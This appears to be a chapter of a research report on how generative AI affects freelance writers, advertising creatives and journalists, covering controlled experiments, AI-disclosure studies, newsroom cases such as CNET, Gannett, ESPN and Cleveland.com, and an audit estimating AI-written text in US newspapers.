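Fabian Stephany, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks AI's effect on freelancers depends mainly on whether their services are standard or complex. Stephany (2026) argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that freelancers with complex expertise can use AI to make their work more valuable, while those who sell interchangeable services lose out. This is compatible with the finding that top-rated freelancers lost as much as others, because a writer can have excellent ratings and still sell ordinary blog posts.

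Many freelancers see AI as a threat mainly to other freelancers. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Naim Bin Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, nine of them in marketing and writing, between May and August 2025. Twenty-one of the 30 used generative AI in their own work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Of those 16, 11 thought it was mainly replacing someone else, such as beginners, people who did only basic tasks, or people in another field.

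Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of the work falls along with the time it takes. One participant said freelancers he knew used to refuse to design a logo for less than five dollars, but people now did it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template websites such as Canva.

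Clients can get a lower price just by saying they could use AI instead. Israt Jahan (a pseudonym), who works in search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said that when she asks clients why they are offering less, they tell her, "I can do this with AI, too." This kind of pay cut would not appear in a count of job posts, because the client still posts the job and hires someone.

Only three of the 30 interviewees directly described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they earned. Most were students Hasan found through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so the interviews show how the bind could work but not how often it happens. He proposes testing it by tracking what clients offer for the same task over several years.

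One participant, Sajjad Hossain (also a pseudonym), a 24-year-old student, had already given up graphic design for academic writing because AI could do the basic design tasks in two minutes. In part of the academic writing market, Kenyan freelancers who wrote essays for American students had lost much of their work two years earlier, within months of ChatGPT's release, according to Zhu's article for Imperial College London.

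## Experiments on whether AI helps or stands in for skilled creators

Freelance platform data could not show why clients ordered less writing, or whether AI could do the work as well as human writers. Experiments can test AI's effect directly. Researchers let a random half of a group of writers use a chatbot and compare the two halves' work, or they show readers a human text and an AI-generated one without saying which is which.

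### Professional writing with an early ChatGPT

In an experiment in January and February 2023, ChatGPT cut professionals' writing time by 40% (Noy and Zhang, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals. About a quarter were marketers or grant writers, and the rest were managers, consultants, analysts and human resources staff. Each participant did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

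On the second task, participants without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and those with it took 11 minutes less. The average grade was about 18% higher with ChatGPT, at 4.5 compared with 3.8. With ChatGPT, participants who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points, while the best kept their high grades and finished faster. The correlation between participants' grades on the two tasks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so more than half of the original gap between weaker and stronger writers disappeared.

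The gap narrowed mainly because ChatGPT did the writing. A third of the participants with access said they had submitted its first answer unedited, which Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting". Those who edited spent an average of 3.3 minutes on it, and longer editing did not lead to better grades. Graders also scored some raw ChatGPT answers, which did as well as the participants' versions. The workers saved time, but on these tasks their employers could have got equally good answers directly from ChatGPT.

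The tasks suited ChatGPT because each fitted into a short prompt and required neither accurate facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their jobs, mostly because it lacked such knowledge. Noy and Zhang noted that newer versions were already more accurate, that some could check facts online, and that users could supply background information. Their 40% time saving therefore applies to an early chatbot on favourable tasks, and a newer model could save more or less time, depending on the job. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled experiments but only 15% to 30% in field experiments, which test real working conditions.

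Motivation may also change over a longer period. Noy and Zhang's participants enjoyed the task more with ChatGPT. But in a survey experiment described in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, people who believed AI had done the creative part of a task found the task less meaningful and put in less effort.

### Story ideas from GPT-4

Writers can also use AI for ideas and write the text themselves. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They did not look for professional writers. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing that AI was involved.

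Access to one AI-generated idea raised ratings of a story's novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Ratings of "usefulness", which here meant roughly how publishable the story was, rose by 3.7% and 9.0% respectively.

Before writing, each participant took a short creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as different from one another as possible. Low scorers gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. With access to five ideas, low scorers' stories were rated up to 26.6% better written, which brought them level with those of high scorers.

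The stories in both AI groups were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close those numbers were to the average for the other stories. The increase was about a tenth of the full range of similarity scores among stories by people working alone. Each writer had a reason to use AI, but readers got less variety.

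### Expert writers against models trained on an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes at imitating 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers were paid $75 per passage of up to 450 words and had no time limit. They received 20 samples of the imitated author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the passage's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

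The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, training it further on each author's complete books minus the passages that the writers had to imitate. Readers then saw one human passage and one AI passage without labels, and chose the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers.

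| Share of comparisons in which readers chose AI | Instructions only | Fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, writing quality | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | about 57% | 70% |
| Expert readers, style | about 29% | 74% |
| General readers, style | about 51% | 80% |

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. For style, it puts the odds of an expert choosing the fine-tuned model at 8.16 times the odds of choosing the human writer. But experts chose the model 74% of the time, which is a little less than three times as often as they chose the human writer. The odds ratio is roughly the square of that number, apparently because the analysis counts each comparison twice, once for each passage. The figures given here for instructions only are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

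Fine-tuning changed the experts' preferences more than those of the general readers, who already leaned towards AI on writing quality. The researchers attribute part of the change to removing AI habits such as clichés. An AI-detection program flagged 97% of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The comparison understates the full cost of using AI, because the $81 covers only raw text that someone still has to plan, join up and edit.

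The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Each fine-tuned model supplied one passage, so the preference for fine-tuned AI rests on 30 AI texts. The human writers were imitating someone else's voice, whereas most novelists write in their own, and they followed instructions that specified what should happen. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that choosing words, rhythm and point of view still requires original composition. That is fair, but a novel is more than 200 times as long as these passages, and its author also has to invent and sustain a plot. The study shows that models from 2024 could compete with trained writers on passages about a page long.

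Readers outside the study showed a weaker preference for AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones.

Researchers and judges disagree about which authors AI threatens most. In a copyright case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that famous authors would lose few sales to AI, while newcomers might struggle to get noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues think famous authors are at risk too, since readers in their study liked AI imitations of those authors' distinctive voices. But those readers chose passages without seeing an author's name, which is much of the reason people buy a famous novelist's books.

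### Advertising in front of real customers

Advertising experiments can measure what people do as well as what they say they like. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person, and others with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could read the screen, chat, rewrite text and choose or generate images, all without waiting for instructions. The 2023 version of ChatGPT used in Noy and Zhang's experiment could do none of these things unprompted.

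People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people in human pairs. The totals imply about 5.8 ads for one person with AI and 7.7 for two people, so replacing one of the two people with AI cut output by only about a quarter. Ju and Aral conclude that the AI was a partial substitute for a second person. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the results don't show how much more one person could produce with AI than without it.

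Separate raters scored the human–AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their images slightly lower. The text was also more uniform. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. The participants came from the general public, so the results are more relevant to a company making its own ads than to a professional agency.

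Professional ad copy may have little advantage over AI-written copy. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people compared ads from a language model with ads by human experts and chose the model's ads 51.14% of the time, practically a tie.

Images have produced more varied results. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied ads that Taboola placed on news sites in the summer of 2023. It used 1,186 cases in which an advertiser had started several ads for the same campaign on the same day, some with AI-generated images and some without. The images were not assigned at random. In the raw totals, AI images drew clicks from 0.76% of views and other images from 0.65%, but comparing only ads from the same campaign and day showed no clear difference.

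AI images beat human-made ones when people thought a person had made them, and people thought this of more than 45% of the AI images. Strong colours made viewers suspect AI, while large faces made them suspect it less. The AI images came from Stable Diffusion 2, so better generators may produce fewer that look artificial.

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose found a larger advantage for AI. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, ads that AI created from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but the team found no significant improvement when it used AI to modify the experts' ads. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that viewers found the modified ads less realistic.

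Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura combined an image generator with software that chose among its pictures. Their abstract for *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes two statistical models that predicted which pictures would attract clicks and which would suit the brand. The system learned from tests as it ran. In an Instagram campaign for an outdoor activities company, its pictures had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026).

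That lead of about 50% came partly from the selection software, because another AI system that chose pictures only for their looks reached 0.78%. The lead also depended on the designer. In a second test 18 months later, the system scored 3.38% and the company's new human-designed campaign 3.24%, a lead of only 4%. Marketers still generated the pictures and checked them against the brand's standards.

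AI can also produce ads that would probably be too expensive to make by hand, such as a personalised video for each customer. MIT IDE's *Personalized AI video ads* reports that such videos drew 9.4% more clicks than personalised image ads and 6.5% more than one generic video. The marketing team kept full control of the message. Software made the extra videos, as it did the Associated Press's extra earnings stories, and it also gave the marketers something new to sell.

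### What changes when people know

Most of these comparisons hid the use of AI. If people value human work for its own sake, a label could protect some of the demand for it.

In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Rob Seamans and their colleague Berg gave everyone the same writing sample and varied only what people believed about its author. Ratings fell when readers thought AI had written it or had helped a person write it, mainly because the work then seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross business school. The drop persisted across different kinds of writing and despite several attempts to reduce it.

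A lower rating reduces a writer's income only if readers also pay less. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. They let half of their 654 participants believe that Brown had written it, and told the other half that ChatGPT had. The story stopped halfway through, and participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. Participants knew that the researchers would draw a price at random and charge it to anyone who had offered at least that much, so they had no reason to understate their offers.

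Participants who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. Yet the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and both groups were willing to work for almost the same time. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label made no significant difference to offers.

Labels may still affect what people pay. Across all participants in the experiment, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict an offer about 1.3 cents lower, roughly 7%, and the sample was too small to rule that out. The participants had also already read half of the story. In a bookshop, they could avoid the AI book from the start or buy a human-written one instead.

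News readers also seem fairly indifferent to whether pictures are made by AI. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and many participants could not later remember where the picture came from. An outlet that replaced some of its photographers or illustrators with AI might therefore lose few readers, although an experiment with a single article can't show how years of AI pictures would affect its reputation.

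Labels had a much larger effect on advertisements. Lee and colleagues found that disclosure cut clicks by up to 31.5%, which The Decoder describes as a comparison with unlabelled human ads. On that basis, for every 100 clicks on a human ad, the best unlabelled AI ad would get about 119 and a labelled one only about 69, so the label would remove about 42% of the clicks. People lose nothing by ignoring an ad, whereas Abel and Johnson's readers had to give up the ending of a story. Where advertisers have to disclose AI, human designers may therefore keep an advantage that blind tests do not show.

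### From productivity to jobs and pay

A time saving like Noy and Zhang's could lower or raise hiring, depending on how much clients' orders grow, as in the illustrators' example. A writer who takes 40% less time on each piece can produce two thirds more in the same hours, so an agency's orders would have to grow by two thirds to keep all its copywriters busy.

Noy and Zhang thought demand for programming might grow enough to preserve jobs, but were less sure about advertising. They also suggested that AI could directly reduce demand for some writing. Customers may care less about a company's carefully written messages once a chatbot can write them, because the messages no longer show that someone put time and thought into them.

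Narrower skill gaps could also affect experts' pay. Suppose an expert copywriter charges $400 for a piece and a beginner charges $150. If AI makes the beginner's work almost as good, fewer clients will pay the extra $250. But the expert also works faster with AI, and can write about 17 pieces in the time that ten used to take. If she finds clients for all of them, her income falls only if her price drops below about $240.

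*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes AI's effect on pay as a race between productivity and scarcity. Higher productivity can raise pay, but expertise becomes less scarce as AI lets more people into the occupation. Noy and Zhang illustrate the uncertainty with an advertising department. A senior manager's expertise stays scarce and valuable if the best results come from her directing the AI, but she loses that advantage if ten juniors with well-designed prompts can do just as well.

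The early experiments favour the second possibility for short, routine writing. This is consistent with the evidence from Upwork, where top freelancers also suffered losses. For complex work, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether weaker or stronger workers gain more. An expert's pay also depends on who judges the work. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, expert readers usually preferred the human passages when models had only instructions to follow, but general readers more often thought the AI passages were better written. A skilled writer can therefore lose her higher fee if the client can't tell that her work is still better.

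## AI-written news and sports copy since 2023

Publishers began using generative models to write news around the time ChatGPT came out. Within months, some were correcting or withdrawing articles, partly because generative models make mistakes that template systems can't.

### How generative models differ from templates

A generative model composes new text one word or part of a word at a time, based on the request and the patterns it learned from existing texts. Unlike a template system, it doesn't need a table of figures or prepared sentences. A reporter can give it a press release, a transcript of a council meeting or a page of rough notes, and it will produce a finished article. It can also write one from a headline alone.

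But a generative model can state things that aren't in any source. Harlow Tools, the fictional company in the earlier example, had lower revenue than analysts forecast. A template system would report only the shortfall, because the table doesn't include a reason for it. A generative model might add that demand in Europe was weak, since real earnings stories often include a sentence like that. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Telling the model to use only the press release makes them less common but doesn't eliminate them.

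The two kinds of software also need different checks. A fault in a template recurs in every story that meets the same conditions, as with Netflix's share split, and a programmer can fix it for all of them with one correction. A generative model may write 20 accurate stories and then misquote someone in the next, so an editor has to check each one.

### Finance articles at CNET

In November 2022 the technology news site CNET began testing an AI engine on basic explainers about personal finance. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that editors produced the outlines first, then expanded and edited the engine's drafts (quoted in *AI in journalism*, a list of AI failures on the trade site Press Gazette; Tobitt, 2026). They published 77 articles, about 1% of CNET's output over the period. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that software was involved,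 according to an Associated Press report on the PBS website.

After critics found factual errors in one of CNET's 77 AI-written articles, the company audited them all and corrected 41, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. One article said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. It would earn $300, but the model gave the closing balance as the earnings, a mistake that is easy to miss in a fluent sentence. Vice found that the same article also gave the wrong monthly payment on a car loan. In another article, CNET replaced phrases that were "not entirely original".

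Guglielmo said only a small number of articles needed substantial correction, while others had incomplete company names or vague wording. More than half of the articles needed a correction even though editors had worked on every one before publication.

CNET paused its AI engine and disclosed its use more clearly in bylines. The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half* quotes Guglielmo telling staff, "We didn't do it in secret; we did it quietly." She also complained that some writers had confused the engine with a tool that inserts numbers into stories about interest rates and share prices, which is closer to a template system. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023) reports that CNET later promised that people would do its hands-on product reviews but was still exploring AI for explanatory articles.

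Guglielmo had hoped the engine would free staff to do more deeply researched work. The test produced 77 short explainers in two to three months, roughly as many as one busy writer could have written, so it cannot have displaced much paid work.

### High school sports at Gannett

The newspaper chain Gannett had a more public embarrassment in August 2023, with match reports from a service called Lede AI. The *Columbus Dispatch* in Ohio seems to have started using them on 18 August, according to Awful Announcing (2023). *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* (Duffy) describes a report on a boys' soccer match that went online with unfilled placeholders for the two teams' mascots. Another report called a game "a close encounter of the athletic kind", and a third described the scoreboard as "in hibernation until the fourth quarter".

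The placeholders suggest that a template system produced the text, though news coverage treated this as a failure of AI. A generative model that wasn't given a team's mascot would probably have left it out or guessed one. MediaPost's *Gannett Backs Off AI Sports Coverage After Outcry Over Glitch* reports that Lede AI's software worked from game scores, and the company said in WNYC Studios' *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that its text was accurate as long as the data was. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what generative models get wrong. It also suggests that nobody read the soccer report before publication, because the placeholders were in its first sentence.

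Gannett paused the trial. It denied that a staff shortage had prompted it and said it was adding hundreds of reporting jobs across the country. Futurism found that Lede AI also supplied many other local publishers, so its reports continued elsewhere.

### Product reviews at Sports Illustrated

In November 2023 Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist. One reviewer's portrait was for sale on a website that sells AI-generated faces. Two people told Futurism that AI had written the articles too.

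The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, denied that AI had written the reviews. It had licensed them from another company, AdVon Commerce, which assured Arena that people had written and edited them all, using pen names for privacy. Arena removed the reviews and ended the partnership. It remains uncertain whether AI wrote the text, though the named authors were invented.

*Sports Illustrated*'s own journalists were "horrified", according to their union, but they had not been writing these reviews. If AI did write the reviews, the people most likely to have lost work were AdVon's writers, who would not appear in any count of newsroom jobs.

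### Match recaps at ESPN and elsewhere

ESPN, the US sports broadcaster, was more open about its use of AI. In September 2024 it began publishing AI-generated recaps of matches in the National Women's Soccer League and the Premier Lacrosse League, which its website had not recapped before. ESPN said the system worked from data on match events, a transcript or both. It also said that a human editor would review each recap and that the byline would be "ESPN Generative AI Services".

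That same week, the forward Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups and an Olympic gold medal, played the last match of her career. ESPN's 215-word recap did not mention her, as Awful Announcing (2024) pointed out. ESPN added her about 12 hours later, according to Mashable (2024). Every sentence in the original recap may have been accurate, but it left out the main news. Any reporter at the stadium would have known that Morgan was retiring, which a list of goals and saves does not show.

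ESPN later used the system for the Summer League, a basketball tournament for young and fringe NBA players. After the Rockets beat the Nuggets 97–86, the headline credited a Rockets player with leading the Nuggets to a win. It stayed up from Saturday to Monday, and the first attempt to fix it left out the word "win". ESPN told Front Office Sports that an editor reads every recap and publishes it by hand, and that an editor had made these mistakes, so human review can also add errors.

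In 2025, Major League Soccer published AI-generated game recaps on its website without editorial review. Front Office Sports' *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps* describes two that carried a notice saying so. Later that year, Yahoo introduced live pages for American football games, with a summary and a running list of important plays. According to *Yahoo is using AI to recap football games in real time*, AI models generate everything on these pages and update it throughout the game. The text changes so often that an editor could hardly approve it.

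No reporter is known to have lost a job because of these recaps. ESPN pointed out that it had recently hired a writer, Jeff Kassouf, and a former player, Ali Krieger, to cover women's soccer, according to Front Office Sports' *ESPN Defends AI Game Coverage Amid Backlash*.

### A reading list of invented books

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list that recommended books that did not exist. The list came from King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. A freelance journalist, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to create it without telling King Features.

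Nobody checked whether the novels existed, though looking one up takes seconds. Buscaglia did not verify the list, and the *Sun-Times* ran the supplement without its own editors reviewing it. Each buyer could assume that someone earlier in the chain had checked it.

King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, who called it "a really bad error on my part". The *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its electronic edition and required outside content to meet its own standards. Buscaglia lost work because he used AI carelessly, not because a publisher replaced him with it. The newspapers were already buying this material from outside instead of having their staff write it.

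### Newsrooms that openly draft with AI

Other publishers have made AI drafts part of their normal work. By April 2024, *Newsweek* was using AI to write first drafts of some stories and ending most articles with a note that linked to its policy, according to Nieman Lab's *Newsweek is making generative AI a fixture in its newsroom* (2024). The news agency Reuters uses AI to turn transcripts into first drafts and press releases into alerts, according to its owner, Thomson Reuters.

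In the summer of 2025 the business magazine *Fortune* rehired a former editor, Nick Lichtenberg, to test whether AI could help it publish breaking news faster, as Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI* (2025) reports. He sometimes writes a headline and asks an AI tool to draft something based on it. He edits the AI drafts before publishing them. By March 2026 he had written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, about three every working day. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*, reported that AI-assisted stories, most of them his, brought in nearly 20% of *Fortune*'s web traffic in the second half of 2025. One AI-assisted story, about Disney appointing a new chief executive, took ten minutes to publish.

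Fortune told readers in 2025 that senior editors verified these stories. Lichtenberg is an editor, and he told Simon and Adami in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties* that he is the last person to check every word, so the author and the final checker may be the same person. He goes back to the original documents and asks companies for comment, but admits that he is less thorough than a magazine's fact-checkers.

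*Fortune* laid off staff about three weeks after Lichtenberg's return. He said he found it hard to see a connection but that it was not his place to comment. The timing makes it unlikely that the results of his experiment caused the layoffs, though managers could have planned both together.

### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

The best-documented newsroom that drafts with AI is Cleveland's *Plain Dealer*, whose website is Cleveland.com. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, hired Joshua Newman to run an "AI rewrite desk". Newspapers used to have rewrite desks where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into stories. In Cleveland, a reporter sends notes and quotations to Newman, who has a version of ChatGPT draft the article. Newman checks the draft, then the reporter reviews it before publication.

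The desk mostly handles short, simple stories from three suburban counties, according to The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026). The newspaper had closed most of its offices outside the city more than a decade earlier, and its newsroom had shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. Some of the stories therefore restore coverage that people were once paid to produce.

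Leila Atassi, the editor overseeing the desk, said the model's output sometimes included made-up material, most often in quotations, but that no errors had reached publication by late February. She told CJR (*In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News*, 2026) that reporters were producing as many stories as before and had gained a day a week for reporting. One reporter, Hannah Drown, used some of that time to visit farmers and ask them about a plan to build industry on their land.

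That is about as good a result as any newsroom has reported, but the people running the experiment reported it after only a few weeks. The *Post* found that Quinn expected the suburban reporters to file four stories a day, which is hard to reconcile with unchanged output unless they were already filing about that many. Four current and former journalists told the *Post* that the growing use of AI had hurt quality and morale, and one of them said the AI stories had few safeguards. Quinn denied this.

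The desk's process also seems to have gone wrong later. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter, found her name on a story that Cleveland.com had published while she was on her honeymoon. She had not written or reviewed it, though its facts may have been right. The site changed the byline to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools, and said it had added her name in error.

Quinn says he does not want to reduce the number of journalists. Mahadevan and Holan of Poynter report that in April 2026 he defended AI-generated videos featuring a talking cartoon skyscraper, writing that the newspaper lacked the resources to make them any other way.

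### Sites that replaced their writers

The owners of some smaller sites replaced writers with AI. Clickout Media, an agency that specialises in raising pages' search rankings, took over the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. By February 2026 it had reportedly fired up to 20 people. It then filled the sites with AI-written stories about casinos, credited to invented writers with fake photographs and biographies.

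In September 2026 Futurism found that another company, Brown Brothers Media, had laid off dozens of writers at sites it had bought, including Space Daily and VegOut, and effectively replaced them with AI. One article from April opened with a stray line from the model, "Now I have all the verified sources I need." Justin Brown, speaking for the company, admitted that it had used invented contributors until May and said human editors now approve every article. Tobitt notes that Futurism still found personal essays that seemed entirely AI-generated, credited to an "editorial team".

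The business site Quartz changed more gradually. In January 2025, under a previous owner, its "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" was publishing AI-written summaries of other outlets' news. Some of its source pages were also AI-generated, according to Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop*. By October 2026, one writer who appeared to rely heavily on AI, Cris Tolomia, was producing nearly all the site's daily reporting. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles on 8 October, mostly rewrites of other sources. That is about one every nine minutes in an eight-hour day, which leaves little time for checking.

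Tolomia's output would once have taken a whole newsroom to write, but Quartz would probably not have paid one to produce so many rewrites. Quartz's newsletters still seem to contain original journalism. The owner may be paying people where it expects a return, since newsletters reach known readers directly, while websites have been losing visitors from Google and social media.

Some new outlets have employed few writers from the start. Ryan Merket founded the US site RuntimeWire in May 2026 and runs it with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, reports that Merket gave the system a transcript from Black Hat, a computer security conference, and it published a story roughly six minutes later, ahead of *Wired* and major newspapers. Similar outlets exist in Canada, Croatia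 and Italy, with varying amounts of human review. These outlets threaten journalists by competing for the same readers.

### What checking costs

The time AI saves depends on how long people spend checking the draft. Suppose a reporter needs an hour to write a short news story from her notes. If an AI draft takes 10 minutes to prepare and 15 to check, she saves 35 minutes. If an editor also has to spend 15 minutes longer on it than on a story the reporter wrote herself, the newsroom saves only 20 minutes.

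If the Cleveland desk saves each reporter one day in a five-day week, it has to serve five reporters to free as much time as Newman's full-time job takes. With fewer than five, the newspaper uses more of an editor's time than it frees for reporters. That could still be worthwhile, because reporters have more time to meet people and find stories.

Copy is easiest to check for someone who gathered the material. Drown can recognise a wrong quotation because she heard the original. CNET's editors had no notes of their own to compare with the engine's text, so they had to redo the calculations. Omissions are harder to catch than errors, because comparing each sentence of ESPN's recap with the match data would not have revealed that Morgan was missing.

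AI has introduced false quotations even at careful publications. In 2026 *The New York Times* attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre a remark that was an AI summary of his views. The technology site Ars Technica fired a reporter who had used ChatGPT on a source's blog post and then published a story containing invented quotations. In both cases a person wrote the article and used AI only to handle source material, so AI output needs checking even when it is used only for research.

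Constant checking is also tiring. Lichtenberg said he had experienced "AI brain fry", a term researchers use for the fatigue of monitoring several AI outputs at once. He added that fast news work had tired him before AI too.

### Extra coverage and lost work

Like the Associated Press's automated baseball stories, ESPN's recaps covered games that the publisher had not been paying anyone to write about, so by that measure the AI took nobody's job. The sports site Defector objects that ESPN could have hired people to cover these leagues and chose not to. Tom Bogert, a soccer writer at The Athletic, similarly said from his own experience that paying people to write Major League Soccer's recaps was not expensive.

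Their objection is strongest where a publisher can afford writers and readers want the coverage. ESPN had gone years without recaps of women's soccer, so it probably would not have hired anyone to write them in 2024. But the sport might later have become popular enough to justify hiring a reporter, and a publisher that already has a free recap of every match has less reason to hire one.

Beginners may lose more than established reporters. Matt Brown, a sports writer, said his first published stories were about high school football around Columbus, the kind of work Gannett gave to Lede AI. He said he might not have his present job without those stories. One *Plain Dealer* journalist worried that AI was depriving younger colleagues of on-the-job training. Quinn has suggested putting new graduates on the rewrite desk so that they learn what makes a good story.

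The known cases can't show whether AI copy more often replaces writers' work or adds to it. Tobitt's list collects scandals, so it leaves out AI copy that caused no trouble and publishers that quietly stopped ordering articles from freelancers. AI most clearly replaced writers at sites whose new owners wanted cheap pages, while it most clearly added to the output of organisations that also had reporters to put on other work. There was a similar difference before generative models between Microsoft's cuts at MSN and the Associated Press's automated earnings stories.

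AI-written copy can also lose freelancers work by making editors distrust them. In April 2026 the *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column by someone using a false identity. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match. He then cancelled three more columns that showed similar signs, and said he would have to be more suspicious of new writers.

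## How much published news is written by AI

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 US newspapers through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a generative model wrote a text. They concluded that AI had written all or part of about 9% of the articles.

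### How the audit worked

The researchers started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working feed, a list of new articles that software can read. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each newspaper. For a few national newspapers, such as *The Washington Post*, they took articles from an archive instead. The sample leaves out print-only newspapers and most online newspapers without a feed.

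Pangram divides an article into segments and scores each one. The researchers used these scores to class 90.9% of the articles as human-written, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The AI-generated and mixed articles totalled 17,059.

A "mixed" label does not show what AI did, which could range from tidying two paragraphs to writing half the story. The researchers also counted articles as mixed if Pangram rated them only "possibly" or "likely" AI, so some mixed articles may contain no AI text.

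The 5.2% figure is firmer, but it is based on the articles' wording, not the work behind them. For example, according to the AI Incident Database, Cleveland's AI rewrite desk helped turn Hannah Drown's notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers into a 600-word article. Pangram might well label that article AI-generated, even though Drown decided what the news was.

### How often the detector is wrong

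All these figures depend on Pangram's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written. Pangram puts its rate for news at 0.001%. At that rate, it would have flagged about two articles by mistake even if people had written all 186,507. At 1%, it would have wrongly flagged more than 1,800.

| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Articles wrongly flagged | Share of the 17,059 flagged articles |
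|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Pangram's own figure for news | 2 | 0.01% |
| 0.08% | A comparison of detectors by Jabarian and Imas | 149 | 0.9% |
| 0.10% | Opinion articles from before December 2022 | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1% | Assumed | 1,865 | 10.9% |

The 0.10% comes from Russell and colleagues, who ran Pangram on 5,029 newspaper opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with a chatbot. Pangram flagged five as AI. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports a similar result for economics papers from 2022, almost none of which Pangram classed as AI.

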